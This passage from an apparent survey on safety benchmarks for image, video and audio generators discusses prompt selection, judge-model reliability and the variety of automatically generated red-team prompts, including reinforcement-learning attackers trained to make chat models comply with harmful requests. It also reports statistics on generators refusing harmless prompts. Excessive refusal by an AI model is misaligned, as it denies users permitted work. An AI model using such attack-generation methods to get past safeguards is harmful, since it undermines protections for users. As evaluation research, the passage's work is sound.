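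Testing prompts on the same generators used to select them is circular. SD3 and FLUX had already produced the intended harm for the selected prompts, so they were likely to do so again. The four older sets were all about 5 or 6 points less effective on these two generators than on the other six, while T2I-RiskyPrompt was 4 points more effective. This suggests that the selection raised its effectiveness on SD3 and FLUX by roughly 10 points.

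Circularity doesn't explain the whole result, though. On the six generators that had no part in the selection, T2I-RiskyPrompt still leads SafeSora by about 16 points. The test of all 14 categories, which counts a prompt as successful if either of two images is harmful, had similar results. SD3 scored highest, at 92.3 percent, but HiDream reached 90.3 percent, slightly above FLUX. Without SD3 and FLUX, the rank correlation between capability and harm rises to about 0.94, though this is based on only six generators.

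The rewriting, the selection or both could explain the remaining lead. Testing the original wording of the surviving prompts would help separate them.

### A stricter rule

Ren and colleagues also created subsets of the Six-CD prompts for harm, such as violence, and for nudity. They kept only prompts that had produced the unwanted content in at least four of five images, which left 991 of 6,326 harm prompts and 1,539 of 4,518 nudity prompts.

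Their reasons are that testing a safeguard on a prompt that usually produces a harmless image wastes computing time and distorts comparisons between categories. Most I2P prompts rarely produce harmful images, while prompts that name a celebrity usually produce an image of that celebrity. A developer who compares the raw rates might therefore work on celebrities first, even though better prompts could produce nudity just as easily.

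But five images are too few to judge a prompt. One that works with probability $p$ passes the rule with probability

$$5p^4(1-p)+p^5$$

If 1,000 prompts each work half the time, about 188 will pass the four-in-five rule by luck, meaning that they work on at least four of five images. On a rerun, those 188 will still work only about half the time. Testing the selected prompts on a new set of images would remove this error, but *InGuard* reports a larger problem with newer generators. It says the Six-CD prompts were selected by the four-in-five rule, yet the sexual prompts worked only 11 to 55 percent of the time on five recent image generators. Changes in the generators, a different judge and lucky selection could all have contributed.

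Ren and colleagues tested nine methods of removing unwanted content to show that little is lost by using the subsets. The share of images each method cleaned up correlated at 0.977 between the full harm set and its subset, and at 0.984 for nudity. These correlations suggest that the subsets preserve the broad ranking of methods, but individual scores are less reliable. One method removed 39 percent of the nudity in the full set and 58 percent in the subset. All nine methods started from Stable Diffusion, so the test doesn't cover comparisons between different generators.

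Selecting prompts by their SD3 images can also make a benchmark less useful for testing later generators. Suppose the team drops a prompt for a fake news report because the banners in its SD3 images are illegible. A video generator from 2026 might render the banner legibly, but the benchmark could no longer test this. It would be better to keep every prompt whose scene fits the definition of harm and publish how effective each one is on a few reference generators. Users could then report results for the full set and for the prompts that work reliably.

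### Do the prompts resemble real misuse?

A prompt can reliably produce harm and still be unlike anything a user would write. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text. T2I-RiskyPrompt averaged 86, while I2P and Unsafe Diffusion, two sets of prompts from real users of image generators, averaged about 2,500.

Zhang and colleagues treat low perplexity as a sign of clear meaning. That may be partly right, since user prompts are often lists of loosely connected phrases. But machine-written text tends to have low perplexity under language models, so the gap also reflects how far the rewriting moved the prompts from the way people write. Fluency doesn't fully explain effectiveness, since T2VSafetyBench's prompts have higher perplexity than I2P's (3,143 against 2,587) but work much more often.

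The rewriting also makes the harm easier to spot. A filter that used a list of 20 words for most categories, plus the names of brands, characters and politicians, recognised 92.9 percent of the T2I-RiskyPrompt prompts. When Zhang and colleagues used it to screen prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share that produced harm fell from 79 to 12 percent. These figures overstate how well the filter works, because they took its words from the same prompts. Such a filter would do far worse on I2P, where very few prompts are toxic as text. A company that blocks almost all the rewritten prompts could therefore still be poorly protected against what its users type.

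*InGuard* instead seeks realism by having a model describe real images from the internet. Its sexual prompts were not selected for effectiveness, yet they worked more often than those of five older benchmarks on four of the five generators. Real images make the scenes more plausible, but they show what people have photographed or drawn, which may differ from what they ask a generator to make.

None of these comparisons uses prompts from people known to have misused a generator. The companies that run the services hold those prompts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company studied how harms appear in production and then changed its tests to focus on harmful outcomes rather than matching a taxonomy. The card doesn't include the underlying data, and it warns that the test prompts don't show how often such requests occur.

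That warning applies to every unsafe-output rate. If a generator fails on 1 percent of test prompts, and one real request in 10,000 resembles them, about one request in a million would produce the harm. If one real request in 100 resembles them, about one in 10,000 would. Unrealistic prompts can show that a failure is possible, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens.

### Why harmless prompts are needed

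On a benchmark that contains only harmful prompts, a generator that blocks every request would rank first, with an unsafe-output rate of zero, even though nobody could use it. A fair test therefore also needs harmless prompts as controls, including some that look suspicious, such as a request for a clearly labelled flood drill.

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,600 such prompts for image generators. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote most of them by turning harmless but suspicious chatbot questions into descriptions of images. Gemini also screened the prompts for harm, and people checked a sample of those it had passed. In each category, at least 92 percent were harmless. Gemini then rewrote some of these prompts to produce 1,785 harmful ones.

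| Image generator | Refused harmless prompts | Refused harmful prompts | Safe results for harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, on the ChatGPT website | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

The last column counts both refusals and harmless images. The website version of DALL-E 3 scores best in that column, but it refused more than half of the harmless prompts. The developer version (the API) gave safe results less often but refused far fewer harmless prompts. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the website applies stricter rules because it serves the general public. A score for "DALL-E 3" would be meaningless if readers didn't know whether it came from the website or the API.

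Across generators and categories, safety and over-refusal rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.898. Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, but the API version of DALL-E 3 did better on average than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro on both measures.

For illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5 percent of the harmless prompts and 58.4 percent of the harmful ones. Many of the harmless prompts put a crime in a setting such as a video game, so the filter may have reacted to suspicious words. The website version of DALL-E 3 also refused more of the harmless prompts (74 percent, against 67 percent of the harmful ones), but with 100 prompts of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

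The harmless control prompts also have labeling and selection problems. The control set includes only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. This makes the test efficient, but its refusal rate is probably higher than ordinary users would see. In the copyright category, judges marked up to 24.5 percent of the images from prompts labeled harmless as harmful. Cheng and colleagues treat educational use of copyrighted material as fair, but a stricter company might not, so some refusals in this category may follow from a different policy.

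In *InGuard*, by contrast, no group of harmless prompts produced flagged images more than 3.2 percent of the time, while the rates for harmful groups ranged from 21.6 to 94 percent. This gap is good evidence that the labels distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Few video and audio benchmarks allow the same check, though Multi2AV-Safety includes harmless requests for testing filters.

### What developers publish

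OpenAI reported both errors for Sora 2. To test the filters, it ran thousands of red-teaming prompts through a version of the model without the usual safety training, then checked how the filters handled the results. This keeps the model from refusing a prompt before there is a clip to filter.

| Category | Unsafe content missed | Harmless content blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
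| Sexual content showing a real person | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Other sexual content | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Hate and extremism | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Gore and violence | 4.9% | 3.0% |

The self-harm filter missed the least and also blocked harmless content most often. There are no figures for logos or for fake news specifically, and OpenAI doesn't state how many harmless examples it used.

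Even small error rates matter when most requests are harmless. Suppose one video in 1,000 is unsafe, and the filter's figures for violence apply to all videos. Out of a million videos, the filter would block 951 unsafe ones and miss 49, but it would also block nearly 30,000 harmless ones. The real number of harmless videos blocked would probably be lower, because harmless clips from red teaming tend to resemble unsafe clips more than ordinary ones do.

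OpenAI's newer figures for image generators show more about how the model and its filters each contribute to safety, but they omit over-refusal. In the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the standard mode made violating images 22.0 percent of the time, and the filters caught 96.1 percent of those. The thinking mode, which OpenAI trained to turn harmful requests into safe ones, made violating images only 6.7 percent of the time, but the filters caught just 87.5 percent of them. Both modes ended up about 99 percent safe, a figure that doesn't show how much more the standard mode relies on its filters.

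The September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 divides the results into three outcomes. These figures cover the larger set of categories and three individual categories for the GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst model.

| Test prompts | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
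| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

The final rates for sexual and political content are similar, but the rate for sexual content is mainly due to the filters. For political content, the model may have softened the requests, or the prompts may have been too weak to produce a violation. Running the political prompts on a version of the model without safety training, as OpenAI did for Sora 2, would help show which explanation is right.

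The same card reports an unsafe rate of 1.64 percent for ChatGPT Images 2.0, compared with 0.87 percent for its standard mode in April. The test prompts may have become harder, so the increase doesn't show that the product became less safe. The new model had a lower rate than its predecessor on the September prompts, 1.09 percent, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. Neither image card reports how many harmless requests the filters blocked, so readers also can't tell whether any improvement meant blocking more of them.

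## Can a model be trusted to judge the videos and sounds?

Because watching every clip takes people so long, most benchmarks use a model as the judge. Its mistakes can change which generator looks safest.

### What the judge receives

Miao and colleagues take one frame from each second of a video and send them to GPT-4 with the category's definition and the original prompt. A score of 0.4 means that someone could interpret the frames as unsafe, and 0.6 means that they partly match the definition, so the cut-off of 0.5 falls between the two. If 20 of the 54 harmful clips in the flood example had scored 0.6, raising the cut-off to 0.7 would lower the rate from 27 to 17 percent.

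GPT-4 receives about three of the 72 frames in a three-second Pika clip. Miao and colleagues argue that this is enough because the generators they tested changed the picture only gradually. That was a reasonable assumption in 2024, but it's less safe for newer generators.

If a harmful moment lasts $d$ seconds, starts at a random time and the frames are $\Delta$ seconds apart, the chance that at least one frame shows it is

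$$\min\left(1, \frac{d}{\Delta}\right)$$

If the judging model sees one frame per second, a false news banner that flashes up for 0.4 seconds has a 40 percent chance of appearing in a frame. Taking a fixed number of frames from the whole video can also miss brief content, because the gaps between frames grow with the video's length. In the setting that *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) describes, a segment shorter than 6 percent of the video, or 0.9 seconds of a 15-second clip, can appear in at most one frame.

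Flashing lights are the hardest case for a judge that sees only still frames. A light that flashes exactly five times a second looks the same in every frame taken one second apart. Potter and colleagues point out that static frames can't reveal this danger, yet their judge, GPT-4o, receives only ten frames per video. GPT-4o can at best guess at flashing from differences between the frames, so the finding that all seven generators are unsafe in the physical harm category is poorly supported. Still frames also contain no sound, so the judge can't assess the speech that many generators now produce.

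### When the judge knows the prompt

The original prompt can help a judge interpret an unclear scene, but it also describes the harm. If the prompt asks for a banner naming a real town, the judge may report that name when the video shows only a grey smudge. Miao and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to rely on the frames instead of the prompt, but this may not be enough. In their public figures category, GPT-4 marked 97.3 percent of Open-Sora's videos as unsafe, while human reviewers marked 87.2 percent. The researchers note that some of the people in these videos were unrecognisable and suspect that GPT-4 applied a looser standard. The names in the prompts may also have influenced its judgments.

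*SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a safeguard for chat models that accept audio, found a related error in a judge of written answers. Annotators labelled 500 answers without knowing the judge's verdicts or which model had written each answer. The judge flagged as harmful 43 of the 314 answers they labelled safe, because it reacted to a sensitive topic rather than to what the answer said. It missed only 3 of the 186 harmful answers.

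A team could measure how the prompt affects the judge's verdicts by giving the judge the same harmless clips twice, once with a harmful prompt and once with a harmless one. Any consistent difference would come from the prompt.

### How closely GPT-4 matched people

To check GPT-4, Miao and colleagues had 60 volunteers watch the full videos and reported the correlation between the volunteers' judgments and GPT-4's. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

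A judge's scores can correlate highly with people's scores and still give the wrong unsafe-output rate. Suppose people score four clips 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the judge scores each one 0.2 higher. The correlation is 1, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the judge counts two clips as harmful, while people count one.

The overall correlation in the first version of T2VSafetyBench was 0.826, and it exceeded 0.8 in eight of the 12 categories. The table shows the rates for two generators, with the human reviewers' figures in brackets.

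| Category | Correlation | Pika | Open-Sora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbing content | 0.602 | 73.4% (97.8%) | 93.0% (83.2%) |
| Misinformation | 0.755 | 67.8% (72.8%) | 81.3% (76.6%) |
| Copyright and trademark | 0.880 | 13.1% (10.3%) | 44.5% (41.8%) |
| Temporal risk | 0.889 | 81.3% (90.6%) | 3.7% (3.2%) |
| All 12 categories | 0.826 | 53.4% (59.0%) | 53.9% (52.1%) |

GPT-4 rated Open-Sora worse than Pika for disturbing content, while people rated Pika worse. The overall ranking also depends on the judge, though GPT-4's figures for the two are almost identical. Miao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 doesn't fully recognise what frightens people when a scene contains no gore.

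The high correlation for temporal risk is surprising for a judge that receives so few frames. It may be inflated, because it is a single figure for all four generators and Pika made most of the unsafe clips. A judge could score well just by distinguishing Pika's lively clips from the other generators' nearly static ones.

Dai and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the crowdworkers who labelled SafeSora. The two largely agreed on which harm labels applied to a video, but they often disagreed on preferences, such as which of two videos was more informative. Agreement on preferences fell towards chance level, 50 percent, as GPT-4o received more frames. The researchers think the harm labels were easier because a single frame is usually enough to assign them. If so, the agreement on harm labels is only weak evidence that GPT-4o can judge harm that develops over time.

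A more recent judge, the Qwen3.5 model in *VPA-Guard*, did worse on video. Its correlation with experts was only 0.546 for finished videos, and it agreed with them more closely on the text and images that went into those videos. However, its video scores were off by an average of only 0.75 points on a five-point scale. The correlation could be weak despite this small error if most videos had similar scores, leaving little variation to track.

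### Three models against three experts

Jiang and colleagues tried three automatic judges: Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite. The three models were unanimous on only 62.29 percent of the outputs. People who checked the results found that the models missed harm conveyed by sound and picture together, as well as harmful text and symbols in the frames. Three experts replaced the models and were unanimous on 96.26 percent of the 32,592 outputs.

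Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is how often two judges agree on average, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree if each verdict were drawn at random from the overall mix of verdicts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On average, two experts agreed on 97.5 percent of the outputs. Because the experts marked about three quarters of the outputs as harmful, chance alone would produce 62.8 percent agreement, so kappa is 0.933. The same formula gives a kappa of about 0.50 for the three models.

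The number of votes required has little effect on the experts' results but a large effect on the models'. The models' figures for one vote and for all three can be calculated from the published rates.

| Votes needed to call an output harmful | Three models | Three experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 67% | 77% |
| At least two | 49% | 76% |
| All three | 30% | 73% |

Even with the loosest rule, the models found fewer harmful outputs than the experts' majority did. There must be roughly 2,700 outputs that most experts considered harmful but no model flagged. The experts also applied a strict rule that a clip had to show the intended scene. But they knew what that scene was, which may have helped them notice it or led them to see it wrongly in unclear clips. They had also trained together, so their agreement shows that they applied the rule consistently, not that the rule was right.

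### Why these figures can't be compared

GPT-4's score of 0.826 in 2024 is a correlation between its judgments and people's. The 62 percent reported for newer models in 2026 is the share of outputs on which three models agreed with one another, and three models can all be wrong in the same way. The two figures therefore don't show that judging got worse. The kappa of 0.933 measures only how well people agreed with other people.

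The same verdicts can also look better or worse depending on the measure. For the 500 answers in *SARSteer*, the judge and the annotators agreed 90.8 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.811. Treating the verdicts as zeros and ones gives a correlation of 0.82, almost the same as GPT-4's in T2VSafetyBench. But the judge called 45.2 percent of the answers harmful, eight points more than the annotators' 37.2 percent. Readers could miss an error of that size if a benchmark reports only a correlation.

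### Judging sound

Wang and colleagues used crowd workers for TTA-Bench because they had no ready-made detector and because earlier research on toxic speech had focused on what the words meant, while a transcript doesn't help in judging a scream or mocking laughter.

Models that process sound directly now do some of the judging, as in AUTEUR. Kang and colleagues tested several such models on recordings without speech, such as gunfire, crashes and cries of distress. Gemini 3 classified 75 percent correctly, GPT-Audio 72 percent, Qwen3-Omni 61 percent and Audio Flamingo 3 60 percent. The last two supplied the harm scores for AUTEUR's training. Even the higher figures are uncertain, because a separate breakdown in the same paper lists sound detection on these recordings at only 57 percent for Gemini 3 and 45 percent for GPT-Audio.

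Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, tested audio models, including Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, as judges of harm in spoken conversations. They had GPT-4o rewrite one turn of a safe conversation to make it harmful, at one of five levels of severity, and used speech software to generate the audio for the new turn. Audio gave the judges information that the transcript lacked, but adding it to the transcript didn't help every model and interfered with some. Some setups detected harm but barely distinguished mild cases from severe ones, while others hardly reacted to mild harm.

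People also made mistakes. Five raters each labelled 160 of the conversations, and on average they recognised 97 percent of the harmful ones but also flagged 15 percent of the safe ones. Ivry and Watanabe suspect that the procedure encouraged raters to see harm in safe conversations. The same could have happened with TTA-Bench's toxicity raters.

*AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests whether audio models refuse harmless requests, uses a group of language models as its main filter for test items. Three people checked 50 items and gave identical answers to one question about harmlessness 84 percent of the time. The paper treats this as a sign that human judgment of speech is unreliable and that a group of models is more consistent. But models can agree and still be wrong, and the three models in the study by Jiang and colleagues weren't consistent.

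None of these studies compares a model's labels for generated sound effects with labels from people who had not seen the model's. Until someone runs such a test, automatic scores for sound effects deserve less trust than those for video.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

Even with a perfect judge, a benchmark must choose how to combine the judgments of several outputs from one prompt. Suppose each output is harmful with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If one harmful output is enough to count as a failure, the same generator fails on 30 percent of prompts with one output each, 51 percent with two and 76 percent with four.

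The rule can also reverse the ranking of two generators. In the table, every prompt on generator A produces harm 30 percent of the time. On generator B, 40 percent of the prompts always produce harm and the rest never do.

| Rule, with four outputs per prompt | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all outputs that are harmful | 30% | 40% |
| Prompts with at least one harmful output | 76% | 40% |
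| Prompts with at least two | 35% | 40% |
| Prompts with four | 1% | 40% |

Generator A is safer by every rule except "at least one". That rule is useful for testing whether a persistent user could get a harmful clip. The share of outputs that are harmful is better for estimating how many harmful clips a service would produce. Publishing both takes no extra work and shows whether the harm comes from a few prompts that reliably produce harmful clips or from many that occasionally do.

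### Correcting for a judge's errors

If a team knows how often its judge errs, it can estimate the true rate. Let $q$ be the measured rate, $f$ the share of harmless clips that the judge wrongly flags, and $m$ the share of harmful clips that it misses. The true rate $p$ satisfies $q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$, so

$$p = \frac{q - f}{1 - f - m}$$

In the flood example, the judge flagged 54 of 180 clips, so $q$ is 0.30. Suppose it makes the same errors as the judge in *SARSteer*, with $f = 43/314 = 0.137$ and $m = 3/186 = 0.016$. Then

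$$p = \frac{0.30 - 0.137}{1 - 0.137 - 0.016} \approx 0.19$$

About 35 clips are really harmful, and the rate for all 200 requests falls from 27 to 17 percent.

The corrected figure is only as accurate as the error rates. If the estimate of $f$ came from 100 harmless clips, its margin of error would be about 7 points, and $p$ could be anywhere from 12 to 25 percent. The formula can also give a negative rate, as it would here if the judge had flagged only 10 percent of the clips. A negative rate usually means that the error rates were measured on unsuitable material.

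If one flagged output out of four were enough to fail a prompt, a judge with $f = 0.137$ and independent errors would fail about 45 percent of harmless prompts.

Error rates from one study can't simply be reused in another. *SARSteer* describes its judge's bias as one-sided and treats the measured rates as upper bounds, which is nearly right for that judge. The models in the study by Jiang and colleagues erred in the other direction. If the experts' labels are correct, the models' majority verdict missed at least 40 percent of LTX-2's harmful clips and at least 23 percent of Seedance's. The two generators were 15 points apart by the models' verdict and 40 points apart by the experts' labels. A team therefore needs a sample from each generator, and preferably from each harm category, labelled by people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts.

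### When the same judge screens the prompts

A judge model's errors are much harder to correct if the model was also used to choose which prompts to keep. Teams often discard prompts that rarely produce harm. If a model identifies those prompts, its errors affect which prompts remain in the benchmark.

Suppose a team has 100 prompts that all produce convincing fake news footage. In 60 of the videos a banner carries the false claim, and in the other 40 a reporter speaks it. A judge that receives only still frames flags the first 60 and misses the rest, so the team discards 40 good prompts as ineffective. When the same judge scores the remaining prompts, the success rate is 100 percent, and a hand check of those clips finds no mistakes. If the developer then blocks false banners, the measured rate falls to zero even though the generator still makes every spoken fake.

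False alarms have the opposite effect. If a prompt asks for harmless footage and the judge wrongly flags the result, the prompt stays in the benchmark, and the judge will probably flag its clips again for every generator.

Jiang and colleagues partly avoided this problem. They used Qwen3-Omni to screen their requests, and a related Qwen model was one of the three automatic judges, but the published results rely on the experts' labels. Qwen3-Omni later flagged only 61 percent of the finished requests when tested as an input filter, so the screening also kept requests that the model didn't recognise as harmful. The experts' review of the material that went into the benchmark can't show what the screening wrongly removed. To find out, a team would have to generate clips from a sample of the rejected requests and have people judge them too.

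## How varied are the generated prompts?

A benchmark tests very little if most of its prompts describe nearly the same clip, even if its labels are correct and its judge is accurate. For example, if 91 of 100 prompts for fake news footage describe floods, the misinformation score mostly measures how a model handles requests for fake flood footage, and a developer could improve it greatly by blocking the word "flood".

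### Four measures of variety

The usual measure of variety in wording is Self-BLEU. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the number of words and short phrases that two texts share. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Be a Multitude to Itself*, average it over all pairs in a set of prompts for testing chat models. For prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$,

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\text{BLEU}(x_i,x_j)$$

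A lower score means more varied wording. Like ROUGE-L, it can't tell that two differently worded prompts describe the same scene.

To compare meanings, researchers convert each prompt into an embedding $\mathbf{e}_i$, a list of numbers, and average the distance between pairs:

$$D = 1-\frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\frac{\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j}{\|\mathbf{e}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{e}_j\|}$$

This average can mislead too. If 50 prompts describe one scenario and 50 describe another, with a distance of 0 within each scenario and 0.8 between them, the average is 0.40. A set with ten prompts on each of ten scenarios, again with a distance of 0 within each scenario but 0.4 between them, averages only 0.36, although it covers five times as many scenarios.

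A third measure counts scenarios and takes their shares into account. If a share $p_k$ of the prompts describes scenario $k$, the effective number of scenarios is

$$S = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

The sum in brackets, with its minus sign, is the entropy. Ten equally common scenarios give $S = 10$. If 91 of the 100 news prompts describe floods and the other nine each describe something different, the entropy is 0.50 and $S$ is about 1.65. This set also has ten scenarios, but it is only slightly more varied than a set with one.

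Someone has to sort the prompts into scenarios first, and the result depends on how narrowly the scenarios are defined. The Vendi score doesn't require this sorting. It takes a table of similarities between all pairs of prompts, divides it by $N$, and applies the same formula to the resulting table's eigenvalues (numbers that summarise its structure) instead of the shares. The score depends on the similarity measure used.

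Coverage, the simplest of the four measures, is the share of listed categories that have at least one prompt. The table compares the flood-heavy set with an evenly distributed one, treating the ten scenarios as the full list.

| Measure | 91 floods and nine others | Ten prompts on each scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Effective number of scenarios | 1.65 | 10 |
| Chance that two prompts describe different scenarios | 17% | 91% |

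A team that reports only coverage would make these two sets look equally good.

### Why language models repeat themselves

A language model writes by choosing likely next words, so separate requests for a fake news scene tend to return the same typical scene, such as a flood. The model has no record of its earlier answers to help it avoid repeating them. Lowering the temperature, which controls how far the model strays from the most likely words, can make the repetition worse. If "flood" is three times as likely as "fire" at the normal temperature of 1, it is nine times as likely at 0.5.

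Including earlier prompts in the instruction shows the model what has already been tried, but the model may also copy them, as Miao and colleagues found with GPT-4. Methods that feed a model its own successful prompts are especially prone to this. Li and colleagues tested four versions of FLIRT, the loop that swaps successful prompts into the examples, on chat models. Self-BLEU, where lower means more varied, was 0.91 when the loop always replaced the oldest example, 0.94 when it always replaced the newest, and 0.65 when it replaced the lowest-scoring one. Their own method, which deliberately keeps some low-scoring prompts among the examples, had a Self-BLEU of 0.39, but it differs from FLIRT in other ways too, so those prompts may not be the reason for the greater variety.

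### How training for success narrows the prompts

Training a prompt-writing model by reinforcement learning adds a stronger pressure. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the formula for the model that such training would produce if it ran to its optimum. If $p_0(x)$ is the probability that the original model writes prompt $x$, $r(x)$ is the average reward for that prompt, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original, then

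$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Small differences in reward can remove nearly all the variety in the prompts while barely raising their success rate. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to write about a flood or a bank closure, and that flood prompts succeed 60 percent of the time and bank prompts 50 percent. With $\beta = 0.02$, the trained model writes about floods $e^{5}\approx 148$ times as often as bank closures, or 99.3 percent of the time. With a penalty five times as strong, it would write about floods 73 percent of the time, and its overall success rate would be less than three percentage points lower.

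*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this narrowing in an experiment with two language models. A version of Qwen2.5 learned to write prompts that would make a smaller chat model, Phi-4-mini, comply with harmful requests. It wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 requests, and training favoured those that succeeded. If all 16 succeeded or all 16 failed, Qwen2.5 learned nothing from that request. Early in training, only 39 percent of the groups of 16 contained both successes and failures, so Qwen2.5 learned mostly from requests where it already had some success. Phi-4-mini was also learning to refuse the successful prompts.

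After each update, the prompt-writing model wrote eight prompts for each of 26 other requests. Tava calculated the average embedding distance among the eight and compared it with the distance before training. The table shows the final checks of the three runs.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, as a share of the original | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| The same, comparing prompts of similar length | 71% | 68% | 72% |
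| Success on the first attempt, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success on the first attempt, after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The prompts lost 37 to 39 percent of their spread while becoming far more successful. Some of that loss reflects length, because the prompts grew to as much as about twice their original length, and longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings even before training. Comparing prompts of similar length reduces the loss to roughly 30 percent, though that comparison was not planned in advance and is less precise.

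In two runs, the spread rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its original value before falling, so a team that checked only after the first updates would have concluded that training made the prompts more varied.

Tava also sorted the successful prompts into seven types of strategy. The type that was most common late in training accounted for 63 percent of successes, up from 14 percent early on. The effective number of strategies, calculated by applying the entropy formula to the pooled shares, fell from about 3.8 early in training to 3.0 at the end. This is a moderate loss of variety, although in one run a single type had reached 79 percent.

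The study didn't compare its procedure with a fixed chat model or a different training method, so it can't show which part caused the narrowing. It also measured variety only among prompts for the same request, where the model had no choice of topic. The more serious narrowing happens when the model can choose the topic.

### Varied wording, one topic

Yun and colleagues tested prompt-writing models that could write about any topic. One that they trained only for success kept writing prompts about how to get into a secure computer network. Another was also rewarded for prompts whose embeddings differed from earlier ones. Its wording was more varied, but its prompts still converged on network security. A third was trained with GFlowNets, a method meant to produce each prompt in proportion to its reward instead of producing only the best ones. Its prompts converged on finding out where someone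 lives.

Yun and colleagues report that sets of prompts with a high average embedding distance could still fall almost entirely into one hazard category. They therefore also measured how often two prompts belonged to different categories (last row of the first table above).

*RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the measures by scoring the variety within sets of existing chat prompts in which either the template or the topic stayed the same. Its topic measure uses embeddings from Llama Guard, a safety filter trained to recognise categories of harm. Scores are in hundredths, and higher means more varied.

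| Prompt sets (three of each kind) | Wording | Meaning, general embedding | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template, several topics | 1.1 to 3.7 | 20.9 to 27.2 | 10.9 to 15.2 |
| Several templates, one topic | 2.7 to 8.6 | 25.7 to 49.7 | 2.6 to 5.3 |

On average, the wording measure and the general embedding both rated the single-topic sets as more varied. General embeddings also reflect a text's style and framing, so they are a poor measure of how many kinds of harm a set covers.

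The same happened with prompts from trained models. In attacks on GPT-4o, RedTopic and an earlier method called CALM had nearly the same wording scores, 21.91 and 20.94. But CALM, which repeatedly generated prompts about assassins, had a topic score of 1.07, compared with 13.89 for RedTopic.

RedTopic's topic score is high partly because its training rewarded that measure. The score also depends on the choice of filter. With embeddings from a different filter, DuoGuard, a set of prompts about economic harm alone scored higher than all three sets that covered several topics. More reassuringly, in a separate count across 12 hazard categories, the entropy of RedTopic's successful prompts was 21 percent higher than that of comparable methods. The effective number of categories is the exponential of entropy, so variety can rise by more than 21 percent. For example, an increase in entropy from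 1.5 to 1.815 raises the effective number from 4.5 to 6.1.

### Evidence from image, video and sound prompts

These four studies all tested chat models, so their figures may not hold for video and audio models. A video prompt has to describe a scene, so the model writing it has more details to vary, such as the place, the people and the camera work. But a search that rewards harmful clips will probably also favour scenes that the video generator renders well. For example, if the generator renders water convincingly but lettering badly, the search will favour prompts about floods over prompts about forged documents.

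The closest evidence comes from image generators, where FLIRT also repeated many of its own prompts. The prompts in T2I-RiskyPrompt, which didn't come from a search, repeat keywords instead. Zhang and colleagues found that a single keyword could identify about 90 percent of the prompts about bloody scenes, and another did the same for drug crimes. Some of this repetition is natural, since it is hard to describe a bloody scene without mentioning blood. GPT-4o's rewriting probably added to it, because it was meant to even out differences in length and style.

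The logo prompts needed a much longer list of keywords. Zhang and colleagues started from a list of companies, so the variety came from that list, not the language model. They built the cartoon category the same way, from 143 Disney characters and 60 Pokémon.

The evidence on variety is mostly anecdotal for video and audio prompts. Miao and colleagues, for example, report that GPT-4's output was repetitive. Teams that measure variety should measure it in the generated clips as well as the text, because a prompt about a flooded school and one about a flooded library could produce nearly identical footage of brown water.

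### Similarity cut-offs

The easiest remedy is to delete prompts that are too similar to others. For T2I-RiskyPrompt, Zhang and colleagues compared the texts using CLIP and discarded any prompt with a similarity above 0.8 to another. The keyword results come from the prompts that remained, so the cut-off didn't prevent heavy repetition of words within a category.

CLIP may also be the wrong tool for measuring variety. Ding and colleagues used one version of it to measure topic variety, and a mixture of all topics didn't score highest. They tested it on chat prompts, though, and CLIP may do better on descriptions of pictures, which it was trained to match with images.

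A similarity cut-off compares prompts in pairs, so it can miss a general loss of variety. In Tava's study, the share of near-duplicates (similarity above 0.95) rose from 0–4.5 percent to 13–21 percent. A filter at that level would have let most of the prompts through, even though their overall spread had fallen by more than a third. A stricter filter would catch more, but it would also delete good prompts that differ in one important detail, such as the matched pairs in a bias test.

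### Rewards for novelty

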